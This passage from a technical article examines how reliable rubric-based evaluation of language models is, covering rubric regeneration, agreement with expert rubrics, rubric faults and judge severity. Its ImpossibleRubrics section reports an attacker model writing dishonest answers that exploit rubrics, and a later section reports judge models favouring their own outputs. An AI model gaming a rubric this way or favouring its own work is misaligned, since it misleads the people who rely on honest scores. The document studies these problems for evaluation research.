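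When two systems are graded with the same rubrics, a strict rubric lowers both scores, so some of the random error cancels in the comparison. If none of it cancels, the standard deviation of the lead is √2 × 0.008, or about 0.011, over 100 items. Regenerating the rubrics is then very unlikely to erase a five-point lead, but it could erase a one-point lead. In the earlier example, where system A led by 0.60 to 0.55 on just two items, the standard deviation of the lead could be as high as 0.08, which is more than the lead.

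An evaluator who wants to reduce the random part further should generate more rubrics before repeating the judging. On these figures, averaging over two independently written rubrics would cut the total variance of an item score roughly in half, while judging every patch five times instead of once would reduce it by about 5%.

The errors also have to be close to independent. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average becomes

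σ · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

When rubrics are generated again, a correlation of just 0.05 between the changes in items' scores raises the standard deviation of a 100-item benchmark's average from 0.008 to 0.020. At that correlation, adding more items can't bring the standard deviation below 0.018.

### A benchmark that rewrites its rubrics on every run

Total scores on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark for agents that use external tools, can vary considerably between runs. Each time the default scorer runs, it has a language model write a new list of key points for every task. A judge then marks the task as passed or failed. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax M2.7 on the same 95 tasks 23 times. Its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

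That isn't a measurement of regeneration variance alone, since the agent repeated its work each time and the judge's verdicts vary too. Pass-or-fail marks are also noisier than weighted shares. But the spread is surprisingly large even so. With an average pass rate of 69.4%, independent variation across 95 tasks could produce a standard deviation of at most

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points, and less if some tasks are easier than others, as they surely are. The observed 5.4 points suggest that something moved many tasks in the same direction within a run, such as a tool that was unavailable for a while. With 23 runs, though, the excess over 4.7 could still be chance.

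If two developers each run this benchmark once, it grades their systems on different key points. A five-point difference between the systems' scores could easily come from the procedure.

### Errors that all the rubrics share

Regenerating rubrics with the same model and instructions can't reveal β. If the agent always leaves out a certain kind of requirement, all three of its rubrics will lack it, and their scores may still agree closely. The 0.081 is therefore only the part of the item-sampling error that changes from one rubric to the next.

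To see some of the rest, one has to change the generator. Raghavendra and colleagues had seven models write rubrics for SWE-bench Verified and used each model's rubrics to score the reference patches, which all pass their tests:

| Rubric writer | Average score of the reference patches |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.80 |
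| Meta CWM | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 |

With hundreds of tasks, random variation in each average should be well under a point, so choosing a different top model to generate the rubrics can change the average score by up to six points. Qwen3-32B's average is lower still, but it produced usable rubrics for only about three-quarters of the tasks, so its average may cover a different mix of tasks.

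The judge was also less consistent on criteria from the weaker generator. Raghavendra and colleagues had a judge decide 100 criteria from each of two generators five times. Its verdict changed at least once for 2% of Sonnet 4.5's criteria and 9% of Qwen3-32B's. Vague criteria add rating error as well as item-sampling error, so the two types of error aren't entirely separate.

Shifting every system's score equally doesn't affect comparisons between them, but a shared error can also favour some systems over others. To look for such an error, Gerek and colleagues divided the passing patches by how closely their code resembled the reference patch. Similar patches averaged 0.872, compared with 0.777 for dissimilar ones, and the gap was widest on the criteria about which parts of the code to edit. Some criteria apparently describe the reference patch rather than what any solution must do, despite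 the instructions.

Systems differ in how often they write such code. A stricter measure is the share of the reference patch's added lines that appear in a system's passing patches. A small model fine-tuned on similar tasks reproduced 78% of them on average, the system built on Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced 51%, and the other thirteen between 26% and 38%. If resemblance earns extra points, the first two systems gain them across the whole benchmark, and adding tasks won't remove the advantage. Some of the advantage may be deserved, because patches that resemble the reference patch may also be better, but the test results can't show whether they are.

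The same limit applies to other parts of the scoring procedure. In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), a study of students' music analyses, researchers took the median of repeated runs, but one way of prompting the model was still harsher than the teachers and another was still more lenient. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding items does not reduce a judge's tendency to favour a particular system either.

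### Redrawing rubrics under attack

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) regenerated rubrics for a very different kind of task. Their percentages measure how easily a dishonest answer can exploit a rubric, so they describe rubric writers rather than the systems a benchmark would rank.

Each of the 169 tasks pairs a question that calls for a firm conclusion with documents that don't support one, so an honest answer has to say so. A language model, given no hint that the question is unanswerable, writes a rubric from the question and documents. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge scores that answer and a prepared honest one, and a checker decides whether the attacker's answer breaks the rules for honest answers to that question. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks the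 rules and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents reported no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

On 150 tasks, the eleven rubric writers had exploitation rates between 8% and 26%. Qin and colleagues then took 45 hard tasks and had three of the writers produce several new rubrics for each:

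| Rubric writer | Rate with one rubric per task | Rate over new rubrics | Rubrics per task | Tasks exploited under some rubrics but not others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 63% | 6 | 27 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 82% | 3 | 7 of 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 82% | 3 | 12 of 45 |

All three rates fell, but this doesn't mean single rubrics generally make a writer look worse. The 45 tasks counted as hard because earlier rubrics had failed on them, and some of those failures were due to bad luck and might not recur with new rubrics. Rates of 96% and 98% also have almost no room to rise.

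For Opus 4.8, the result on 60% of the tasks depended on which rubric the model wrote. That figure isn't comparable with the other two, because mixed results are more likely when a task has more rubrics. If each rubric for a task had an 80% chance of being exploited, three rubrics would give mixed results 48% of the time and six would do so 74% of the time. Each new rubric also came with a new attack, so the mixed results also reflect differences between attacks.

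Totals were also stable in a smaller test with GPT-5.6 Sol, as Gerek and colleagues had found. With three rubrics for each of 20 tasks, the attacker exploited 7, 7 and 6 tasks, but the result changed for three tasks. The different rubrics may not have caused these changes, because 3 of 22 results also changed when Qin and colleagues repeated the procedure with identical rubrics.

The prepared honest answers give a cleaner comparison because their text never changes. On those 20 tasks, generating a new rubric changed the honest answer's score about twice as much as scoring it again with the same rubric. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the fourfold difference for coding patches.

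Large differences between writers remained when each task had several rubrics instead of one. Opus 4.8 was 25 points better than Sonnet 4.6 with one rubric per task and 18 points better with several (95% interval 8.5 to 27.8 points). The two-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 shrank to less than one point. The absolute exploitation rates are much less certain than these differences. When the researchers changed only the checker and kept the same rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate ranged from 33% to 76%.

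### Rubrics written after reading the response

The generators in these studies write each rubric without seeing the responses it will score. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to read a question and one answer, then write criteria for that answer. A second model scores the answer on each criterion, explains the score and suggests a revision.

Basing the criteria on the answer makes sense for feedback, just as a tutor's comments depend on the essay. Human raters judged these criteria more relevant to the answer than a fixed list of nine, rating them 3.97 versus 3.33 on a five-point scale.

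The criteria change with the answer they are written for. On 180 questions, Du and colleagues compared the words in the names of the criteria, using a distance that is 0 if two rubrics use the same words and 1 if they share none. The average distance was 0.09 between two rubrics written from the question alone and 0.37 between rubrics written for different answers to the same question. The distance measures wording, not scores, but random variation in phrasing can't account for most of the 0.37.

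Rubrics that a model writes after reading each answer are a poor basis for comparing systems because each system is graded on different criteria. Suppose a good answer to a medical question covers the dose, side effects, interactions and when to see a doctor. System A covers everything except interactions, and system B covers only the dose. Under a shared rubric with these four criteria, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.25. If the model instead reads each answer and writes one criterion about something the answer did well and one about something it left out, both systems score 0.5.

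Because each system has its own rubric, the shifts in the earlier rescaling formula no longer cancel. The measured lead is

d + (b_A − b_B)

where d is the lead under a shared rubric, and b_A and b_B are the shifts for the two systems. LiveMCPBench has this problem too when two systems run separately. There, however, the key points come from the task text alone, so chance differences between two runs should mostly average out over many tasks. If a rubric writer looks for faults in whatever it reads, b_A is lower than b_B whenever A's answer is better. The gap between strong and weak systems then shrinks on every item, and averaging preserves the distortion.

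A benchmark can still use responses to find requirements that a rubric writer might overlook. The evaluator would collect the criteria suggested by all the systems' responses, remove duplicates, and score every response against the full list. Those systems would then share a common rubric, but if a new system's response suggests another criterion, the evaluator has to leave that criterion out or score all the earlier responses again.

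## Whether generated rubrics track expert judgement

Regenerating a rubric won't reveal a mistake that the language model makes every time. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but left out the interest rate. One response asked for the rate, and another assumed 3% and calculated a total. The first response won under the human rubric, which rewarded asking for the missing information, but the second won under the generated rubric, which rewarded a correct calculation. A model that made this mistake in every rubric would produce very repeatable scores that favoured the wrong response each time.

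According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the GER-Eval study found that rubrics from one model can agree with each other but not with rubrics from other models.

An evaluator needs to compare a generated rubric with something outside it. For code, this can be a set of tests. For medical or legal advice, it is usually a rubric that experts wrote for the same item.

### Comparing the criteria

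The most direct check is to match the generated criteria against human ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for five ways of generating rubrics. The generated rubrics covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one.

The study calls unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh. Its annotators wrote only two to ten essential conditions per task, while three of the five methods averaged more than 13 criteria, so some of the extras may be reasonable points the annotators left out.

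The result also depends on what counts as a match. Skalnes and colleagues compared generated and physician-written rubrics using an F1 score, which combines how much of each rubric the other covers and equals 1 for a perfect match. The score was about 0.5 when a language model rated how similar two criteria were. It fell as low as 0.1 when two criteria matched only if one logically guaranteed the other.

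Zhang and colleagues used generated and human rubrics to choose the better response in 1,147 pairs. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, the choice agreed with human preference 57.8% of the time under the model's own rubrics and 84.9% under the human ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Across seven judges, human rubrics were better by 22 to 28 points. Sampling more generated rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32, as one would expect if the errors are shared rather than random.

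These pairs were deliberately hard, and in many of them the worse response was longer or better formatted. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work.

### Comparing the scores

Rubrics with different criteria can still rank responses similarly, so a second check is to score the same responses with the generated and expert rubrics and correlate the results. *GenRubric* (2026) did this for 700 queries in healthcare, finance, law and research. Rubrics from its trained generators reached an average rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.46 with expert rubrics.

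*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure using a different method. GPT-5.1 wrote five drafts of each rubric, and the procedure kept the draft that best separated a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then added missing requirements and removed misleading criteria. The researchers used the finished rubrics to rank responses from eight other models. The average correlation with expert rubrics was 0.36 for the first drafts and 0.43 after two rounds of revision. On HealthBench it was 0.39. The best result was 0.52 on PRBench, where the generator also received experts' step-by-step reasoning.

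A correlation of 0.43 is low, but it measures agreement within a single task. With only eight responses per task, a few doubtful verdicts can change their ranking. Averaging over hundreds of tasks would remove most of these chance disagreements, but not an error that recurs across tasks, like the one in the savings example.

Correlation also depends on which responses the evaluator includes. Almost any competent rubric will separate a strong model from a weak one, but that doesn't show it can detect an improvement in a single good system.

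### Editing a response and watching the other rubric

Skalnes and colleagues test this more directly with a method they call interventional transfer. They edit a response so that it passes or fails every criterion in one rubric, then measure how its score changes on the other rubric.

The sample was 105 HealthBench conversations, 15 from each of seven themes, excluding the hard subset. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote rubrics from the conversations alone. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the responses and made the edits, with instructions to change as little as possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each response three times, and the majority verdict counted.

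Suppose the measuring rubric has k criteria, and the response meets m of them before the edit and m′ afterwards. The transfer from an edit to pass the other rubric is

Q⁺ = (m′ − m) / (k − m)

and the transfer from an edit to fail it is

Q⁻ = (m − m′) / m

Each formula divides the net change by the number of criteria that could have changed in that direction. For example, say a response meets six of ten expert criteria. If an edit made to pass the generated rubric raises this to seven, Q⁺ is 1/4, or 25%. If an edit made to fail the generated rubric lowers it to two, Q⁻ is 4/6, or 67%. The study sums the counts over all conversations before dividing.

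| Edit to the response | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail every generated criterion | Expert rubric | Lost 55–70% of the criteria it had met |
| Fail every expert criterion | Generated rubric | Lost 40–65% of the criteria it had met |
| Pass every generated criterion | Expert rubric | Gained 11% of the criteria it had missed with Opus 5's rubrics; no significant gain with the others |
| Pass every expert criterion | Generated rubric | Significant gain only with Qwen's rubrics |

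Changes that lowered a response's score on one rubric usually lowered its score on the other, but changes that raised its score on one did little to raise its score on the other.

No generator's rubrics were best on every measure. Opus 5's rubrics raised expert scores by 11 points more than Qwen's did (95% interval 4 to 17), while the comparisons with DeepSeek's were inconclusive. DeepSeek's rubrics were the most sensitive to responses edited to fail the expert rubric, leading both Qwen's (5 to 14) and Opus 5's (6 to 14) by 10 points. But when responses were edited to fail the generated rubric, expert scores fell 6 points further (3 to 10) with Opus 5's rubrics than with DeepSeek's.

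### Why gains transfer less

Generated rubrics may agree least with expert rubrics on the requirements that a strong system still misses. Skalnes and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 9, how closely each generated criterion resembled the nearest expert one. Criteria that the original responses met averaged about 4.5, and those they missed averaged about 3.5.

The size of the edits also matters, because deleting more than half of an answer will hurt it on almost any rubric. Edits made to fail the whole generated rubric cut responses to 42% of their original length, on average, and edits made to fail the expert rubric cut them to 62%. The edits made to pass a rubric were smaller and lengthened responses.

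The pattern remained when the researchers edited responses for one generated criterion at a time, so length doesn't fully explain it. Edits that made a response meet a criterion it had missed improved no expert criterion in 82% to 87% of cases. Edits that made a response fail a criterion it had met had no effect on the expert rubric in only 47% to 57% of cases. The edits to fail a criterion shortened responses by just 8%, though they changed about twice as many words as the edits to pass one.

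The main results come from one response model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The same asymmetry appeared with most of the other response models tested, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. The study also covers only one medical benchmark, with one judge. The study does not use the criteria's weights, so a minor point counts as much as a vital warning.

### A drop and a gain of the same size

A benchmark number based on generated rubrics may therefore be better evidence of a decline than of an improvement. Suppose a system meets 60% of the criteria in both the generated and expert rubrics, and small changes transfer in proportion to large ones. At the rates in the study, a five-point gain on the generated rubrics would correspond to a gain of about half a point on the expert rubrics, even with Opus 5 as the generator. A five-point drop would correspond to a drop of about three points.

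This calculation is only a rough guide because the edits were aimed at one rubric. If a new version of a system knew more medicine, it would probably improve on both rubrics. The low rate for gains is more relevant when a developer has tuned a system to the generated criteria or similar ones.

Even so, gains under generated rubrics can carry over to expert-written ones. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, using scores from generated rubrics as the reward. On 500 held-out HealthBench prompts, its score under the physicians' rubrics rose by 20.5%. The study's figures imply a rise from about 0.61 to about 0.73, far more than the editing experiment would suggest.

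The two results may be compatible. A small model still misses many ordinary requirements that both kinds of rubric cover, so it can improve on both. The generator of the training rubrics also had more to work from, because it was given example responses, including some by physicians. If this explanation is right, a gain on generated rubrics is more trustworthy for a weak system than for one near the top of the leaderboard.

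### Giving the generator rubrics from similar questions

A generator might write better rubrics if its prompt includes expert rubrics for similar questions. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested this in *RubricRAG* with the model Qwen3-14B. For each new HealthBench query, their system retrieved the 20 most similar queries from a training set and added their physician-written rubrics to the prompt.

| | No examples | Rubrics from similar queries |
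|---|---|---|
| Expert criteria with no close match | 56% | 41% |
| Generated criteria with no close match | 56% | 42% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that overlap | 13% | 17% |
| Rank correlation with expert scores | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Average score of physicians' responses | −0.04 | 0.41 |

The first three rows use a loose similarity threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation is calculated across queries, with one physician response per query. It measures whether the two rubrics give high scores to the same responses, not whether they rank systems similarly.

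Retrieval improved coverage and correlation, but much of the change in the average score came from including any examples at all. With 20 randomly chosen rubrics in the prompt, the average was 0.40 and the correlation was 0.47. The average was 0.37 under the physicians' own rubrics.

One of the published rubrics suggests why the average was negative without examples. The query came from someone in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, who asked what to do if there were complications. The model gave the criterion "avoids suggesting any home management" minus five points, so a response would lose points for doing the right thing. The rubric has 17 positive points and 17 negative ones, and all the negative criteria describe good behaviour, so a perfect response would score zero if the judge applied the criteria literally.

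Dhole and Agichtein also tested whether rubrics scored a physician's response higher than a deliberately poor one, and retrieval improved the results on this test too. However, Skalnes and colleagues found that even expert rubrics scored the physician's response higher in only about 60% of such pairs, so the test is weak evidence of rubric quality.

### Counting one quality twice

The rubric that retrieval produced for the labour question counts one requirement three times, much as HealthBench's haemophilia rubric counted one twice. It gives ten points for advising an urgent transfer to a better-equipped facility and another ten for explaining that complications require rapid transfer, and it deducts ten for failing to stress transfer. A response that omits transfer therefore scores 30 points lower than one that includes it. Because the rubric has 57 positive points, this lowers the item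 score by 0.53. If only the first criterion covered transfer, the same omission would lower the score by 10/47, or 0.21.

If a rubric has ten distinct criteria of equal weight and the generator writes one of them three times, that criterion's share of the score rises from 10% to 25%, and each of the others falls from 10% to about 8%. If a generator tends to repeat criteria about emergency care, a system that always gives such advice gains on each item where the repetition occurs.

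Criteria within expert rubrics also overlap. In the editing experiments, when an edit made a response fail an expert criterion it had met, the same edit made it fail another criterion in that rubric 53% of the time, a higher rate than for any of the generated rubrics. Some of this overlap may be because one deleted sentence had met two separate requirements.

### A taxonomy of rubric failures

Researchers at Snorkel AI published a list of such faults, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), in April 2026. They drew it from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. The original version had eight kinds of failure. The current version, in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), has nine, grouped under reliability (whether different judges would reach the same verdict) and content validity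 (whether the criteria fit the task).

| | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective language | A summary earns ten points for being clear and sufficiently detailed |
| Reliability | Ungrounded verification | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't list them |
| Reliability | Non-atomic criterion | One criterion covers clarity, accuracy, completeness, brevity and interest |
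| Content validity | Missing criterion | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, but only tone and grammar earn points |
| Content validity | Rigid criterion | Code that reads a data file must use one particular library, although the user didn't specify any |
| Content validity | Redundant criteria | An essay earns separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
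| Content validity | Hackable rubric | A recommendation earns full marks for listing ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Content validity | Misaligned criterion | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Content validity | Miscalibrated weighting | A decision memo earns five points for its filename and one for the right decision |

Repeating the judging can expose reliability failures but not a missing criterion, since judges never disagree about something that they aren't told to check.

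Expert authorship doesn't prevent these faults. Aich and colleagues had a panel of five expert personas, all simulated by GPT-5.5, judge which criteria in expert-written rubrics were essential, then compared those judgements with the rubrics' weights. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. The experts' weights may still have been right in those ten cases, because the panel's judgements came from a model.

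Finding the faults automatically is also difficult. Aich and colleagues inserted known faults into good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them. It was right 56.7% of the time and labelled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five language models apply the earlier version of RIFT to the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench Professional. Individual models flagged between 11% and 30% of the criteria as non-atomic. The models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault, but they agreed well when they judged responses, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

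Dixit and Hosseini also measured how scores are affected by one fault, combining several items in a single criterion. Many HealthBench Professional criteria give full marks for "at least one of the following", while others require every item on a list. They split each such criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them and judged the same responses again. If a ten-point criterion lists four acceptable items, a response that mentions one would earn ten points under the original wording and 2.5 after the split.

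With Qwen3.8 27B as judge, splitting all these "at least one" criteria lowered the scores of six systems by 1.7 to 2.9 points but left their order unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, the same change raised the scores of all four systems by 0.45 to 1.42 points, again without changing their order. More than half of that benchmark's "at least one" criteria are penalties, so splitting them reduces the deduction for a single fault. The original wording isn't necessarily wrong in either benchmark, because a physician may have meant any one of the listed points to be enough.

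## How judges affect the total

A sound rubric can still give a misleading score if the judge misapplies it. Suppose many competent judges would on average give system A 0.60 and system B 0.55. A strict judge might take 0.08 off both scores, which leaves A 0.05 ahead. Another judge might favour B's writing style and add 0.06 to B alone, which puts B ahead. Any judge may also reach a different verdict when it reads the same response again.

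In symbols, judge j gives system s the score

x_sj = q_s + c_j + d_sj + e

where q_s is the system's average over all acceptable judges, c_j is the judge's severity towards every system (negative if the judge is strict), d_sj is its extra leniency or strictness towards this system, and e is random error. If the same judge scores both systems, A's lead is

(q_A − q_B) + (d_A − d_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Severity cancels out only because the same judge scored both A and B. Random error shrinks as the number of verdicts grows. But d_A − d_B stays the same size however many items the benchmark has, because the judge treats the two systems differently on every item.

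### How often judges get a criterion wrong

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of how accurately models judge single criteria. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs an AI system's output with one human-written criterion and a human-checked verdict. The outputs are research reports and long records of coding agents at work. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails, so guessing scores 50%.

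| | Best of 18 judges | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5% |
| Coding records | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The best judges tested are about as accurate as people. They date from spring 2026, so newer models may do better. However, the test excluded ambiguous criteria, so accuracy is probably lower on generated rubrics that contain them.

Wrong verdicts have a predictable effect on the average. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a share f of the criteria that a response misses and wrongly fails a share r of those it meets. A response that meets a share s of its criteria then scores, on average,

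s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f = f + (1 − f − r)·s

If the judge's error rates, f and r, are the same for every system, every lead shrinks to 1 − f − r times its true size. Balanced accuracy is 1 − (f + r)/2, so a five-point lead shrinks to about 4.5 points at 94.7% balanced accuracy and about 3.9 points at 89.4%.

Judge errors shrink a system's lead more on some kinds of criteria than on others. On research reports, GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 95.1% for format criteria and 86.4% for reasoning criteria. At those rates, a system keeps 90% of its lead on format but only 73% of its lead on reasoning. The judge therefore changes how much each kind of criterion counts in the total, much as padding a rubric does.

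Verdicts that change from run to run affect the total less. When Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge the same responses eight times, its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria. In the coding study by Gerek and colleagues, repeated judging produced a standard deviation of 0.020, which falls to 0.002 in an average over 100 items.

An evaluator can also let one judge vote several times on each criterion. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, since further votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Asking about several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. On coding records, all six judges tested this way did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points.

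### Severity on a common scale

The many-facet Rasch model adds the judge to the Rasch model. If a system has ability θ and a criterion has difficulty b, the probability that a judge of severity α passes the system is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b − α)))

Here a higher α means a stricter judge. Evaluators can estimate α when several judges apply the same criteria to the same responses, even if each item has its own rubric.

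When the same judge grades two systems, the judge's severity cancels exactly from the difference in their log-odds of passing, but only roughly from the difference in their pass rates. For example, on criteria of difficulty 0, a judge of severity 0 passes a system of ability 2 on 88% of criteria and a system of ability 0 on 50%. A judge of severity 0.5 passes them on 82% and 38%. Both judges rank the systems in the same order, but the gap is 38 points with the first judge and 44 with the second.

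Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to compare language models with people as raters of hate speech. The ratings covered social media comments and ten questions, from the comment's general sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Most questions had five possible answers, so the researchers used a version of the model for ordered answers:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

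P_k is the probability of answer k, where higher answers rate the comment as more hateful. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the question, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up from answer k − 1 to answer k. A severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

They took 70 comments that more than 200 people each had rated, and fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values from human ratings. They then estimated the severity of nine language models on the human scale:

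| Model | Severity in logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 |

All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they called comments hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 and Llama differ by 1.09 logits, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

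A judge's severity also depends on how the evaluator presents the questions. MiniMax M2.5's severity went from −0.40 to −1.03 when it answered one question at a time instead of all ten together. Reversing the order of the questions cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the next higher answer by almost half.

The thresholds had a different problem. "Strongly agree" should need a more hateful comment than "agree", so each threshold should be higher than the one before. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds followed no consistent order, so some answers were never the most likely choice for any comment. Yet the models agreed well with each other on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement), so raters can agree closely even when a scale's steps are out of order. This problem can affect rubrics with partial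 credit, but not pass-or-fail criteria, which have a single threshold.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone. It ranked 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the models placed the three most severe questions much further apart than people did. A high rank correlation between two judges, or between a judge and people, therefore doesn't show that a point means the same to both.

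A single severity figure per model also misses how a model's severity varies between questions. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's general severity predicted. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but they were mostly more reluctant on the severe questions. The strictness of rubric judges varies by type of work too. In RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the opposite.

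Correcting for severity doesn't make model judges interchangeable with people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the statistical model separately to human and machine ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The quality estimates from expert raters and from the seven larger model judges had a rank correlation of 0.69. But the correlation was only 0.09 for how far each summary's ratings departed from the statistical model's predictions, so the human and machine ratings fitted poorly on largely different summaries.

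### Judges that favour particular systems

The best-documented bias is that judges favor their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this first on criteria that a program can check, such as those in the instruction-following test IFEval. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the response. On HealthBench, where criteria need more interpretation, self-preference moved systems' scores by up to 10 points.

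A small difference in a judge's error rates between systems can distort a comparison of their totals. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of the criteria that other systems miss but 15% of those its own system misses. If each system misses 40% of its criteria, the judge's own system scores two points higher than the others, and adding more items to the benchmark doesn't remove that advantage.

An evaluator can add such favouritism to the Rasch model as a separate term. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) did so in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions whose answers GPT-4 had judged. They estimated GPT-4's preference for models from its own provider at 0.411 logits, which would turn an even contest into 60–40. The estimate is weak evidence because they give no margin of error. Their combined correction, which also covers length and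 position, raised that provider's models most, although removing a bias in their favour should lower them.

RuVerBench suggests more broadly that judges and systems interact, because the ranking of judges by accuracy changed with the system that produced the coding record, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. Some of this variation is chance, because only 145 of the coding criteria were unmet, spread across the records of four systems.

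In the same study, on average only 16% to 21% of the errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped, so a majority vote among these judges should correct many of their errors. Pombal and colleagues found that combining judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Why more items can't make up for a single judge

Generalizability theory, another method from educational testing, estimates how consistent scores would be with other judges and items. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, the method divides the variance in scores among its sources and predicts the reliability of alternative designs.

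For a benchmark, the variance that matters is var(s), the variance of systems' true averages. Everything else that changes the systems' relative positions is error. If n_i items and n_j judges each contribute once, the error variance of a system's average is

var(si)/n_i + var(sj)/n_j + var(sij, e)/(n_i·n_j)

Here var(si) is the system-by-item variance, which arises because systems are good at different items. The system-by-judge variance var(sj) is the variance of the d_sj terms above. The last term combines random error with whatever is peculiar to one system, item and judge. Severity is absent because it moves all systems together. Reliability is then

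var(s) / (var(s) + error variance)

If two teams drew fresh items and judges and scored the same systems, this is roughly the correlation they could expect between their results.

Now keep one judge and let the number of items grow without limit. Both terms divided by n_i vanish, and reliability approaches

var(s) / (var(s) + var(sj))

This is the single-judge ceiling. No number of items can raise reliability above it, because var(sj) is divided only by the number of judges.

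Suppose var(s) is 0.004, so systems' true averages have a standard deviation of about six points out of 100. Let var(sj) be 0.001 and var(si) be 0.03, and ignore the last term.

| Judges | Items | Error variance | Reliability | Smallest detectable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0013 | 0.75 | 10.0 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.0010 | 0.80 | 8.8 points |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0008 | 0.83 | 7.8 points |

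Adding a second judge improves reliability more than adding any number of items. The final column is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the difference between two systems, which is √(2 × error variance). System A's five-point lead is too small to detect under any of the three designs, and detecting it would take at least four judges even with unlimited items.

The ceiling applies to claims that should hold for other judges. An evaluator who treats the score as an index can make one particular judge part of its definition, as a statistics office fixes its basket of goods. The judge's leanings are then part of what the score measures, so adding items does make it more precise, but the score only supports the claim that A is better according to that judge.

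### Ceilings measured with real judges

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand measured these variances from about 350,000 scores. The questions came from three public chatbot benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it varied widely. On the public benchmarks, nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations). The judges marked every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

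Six of the judges were current models. The others were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of one judge that Anand reached through a different provider.

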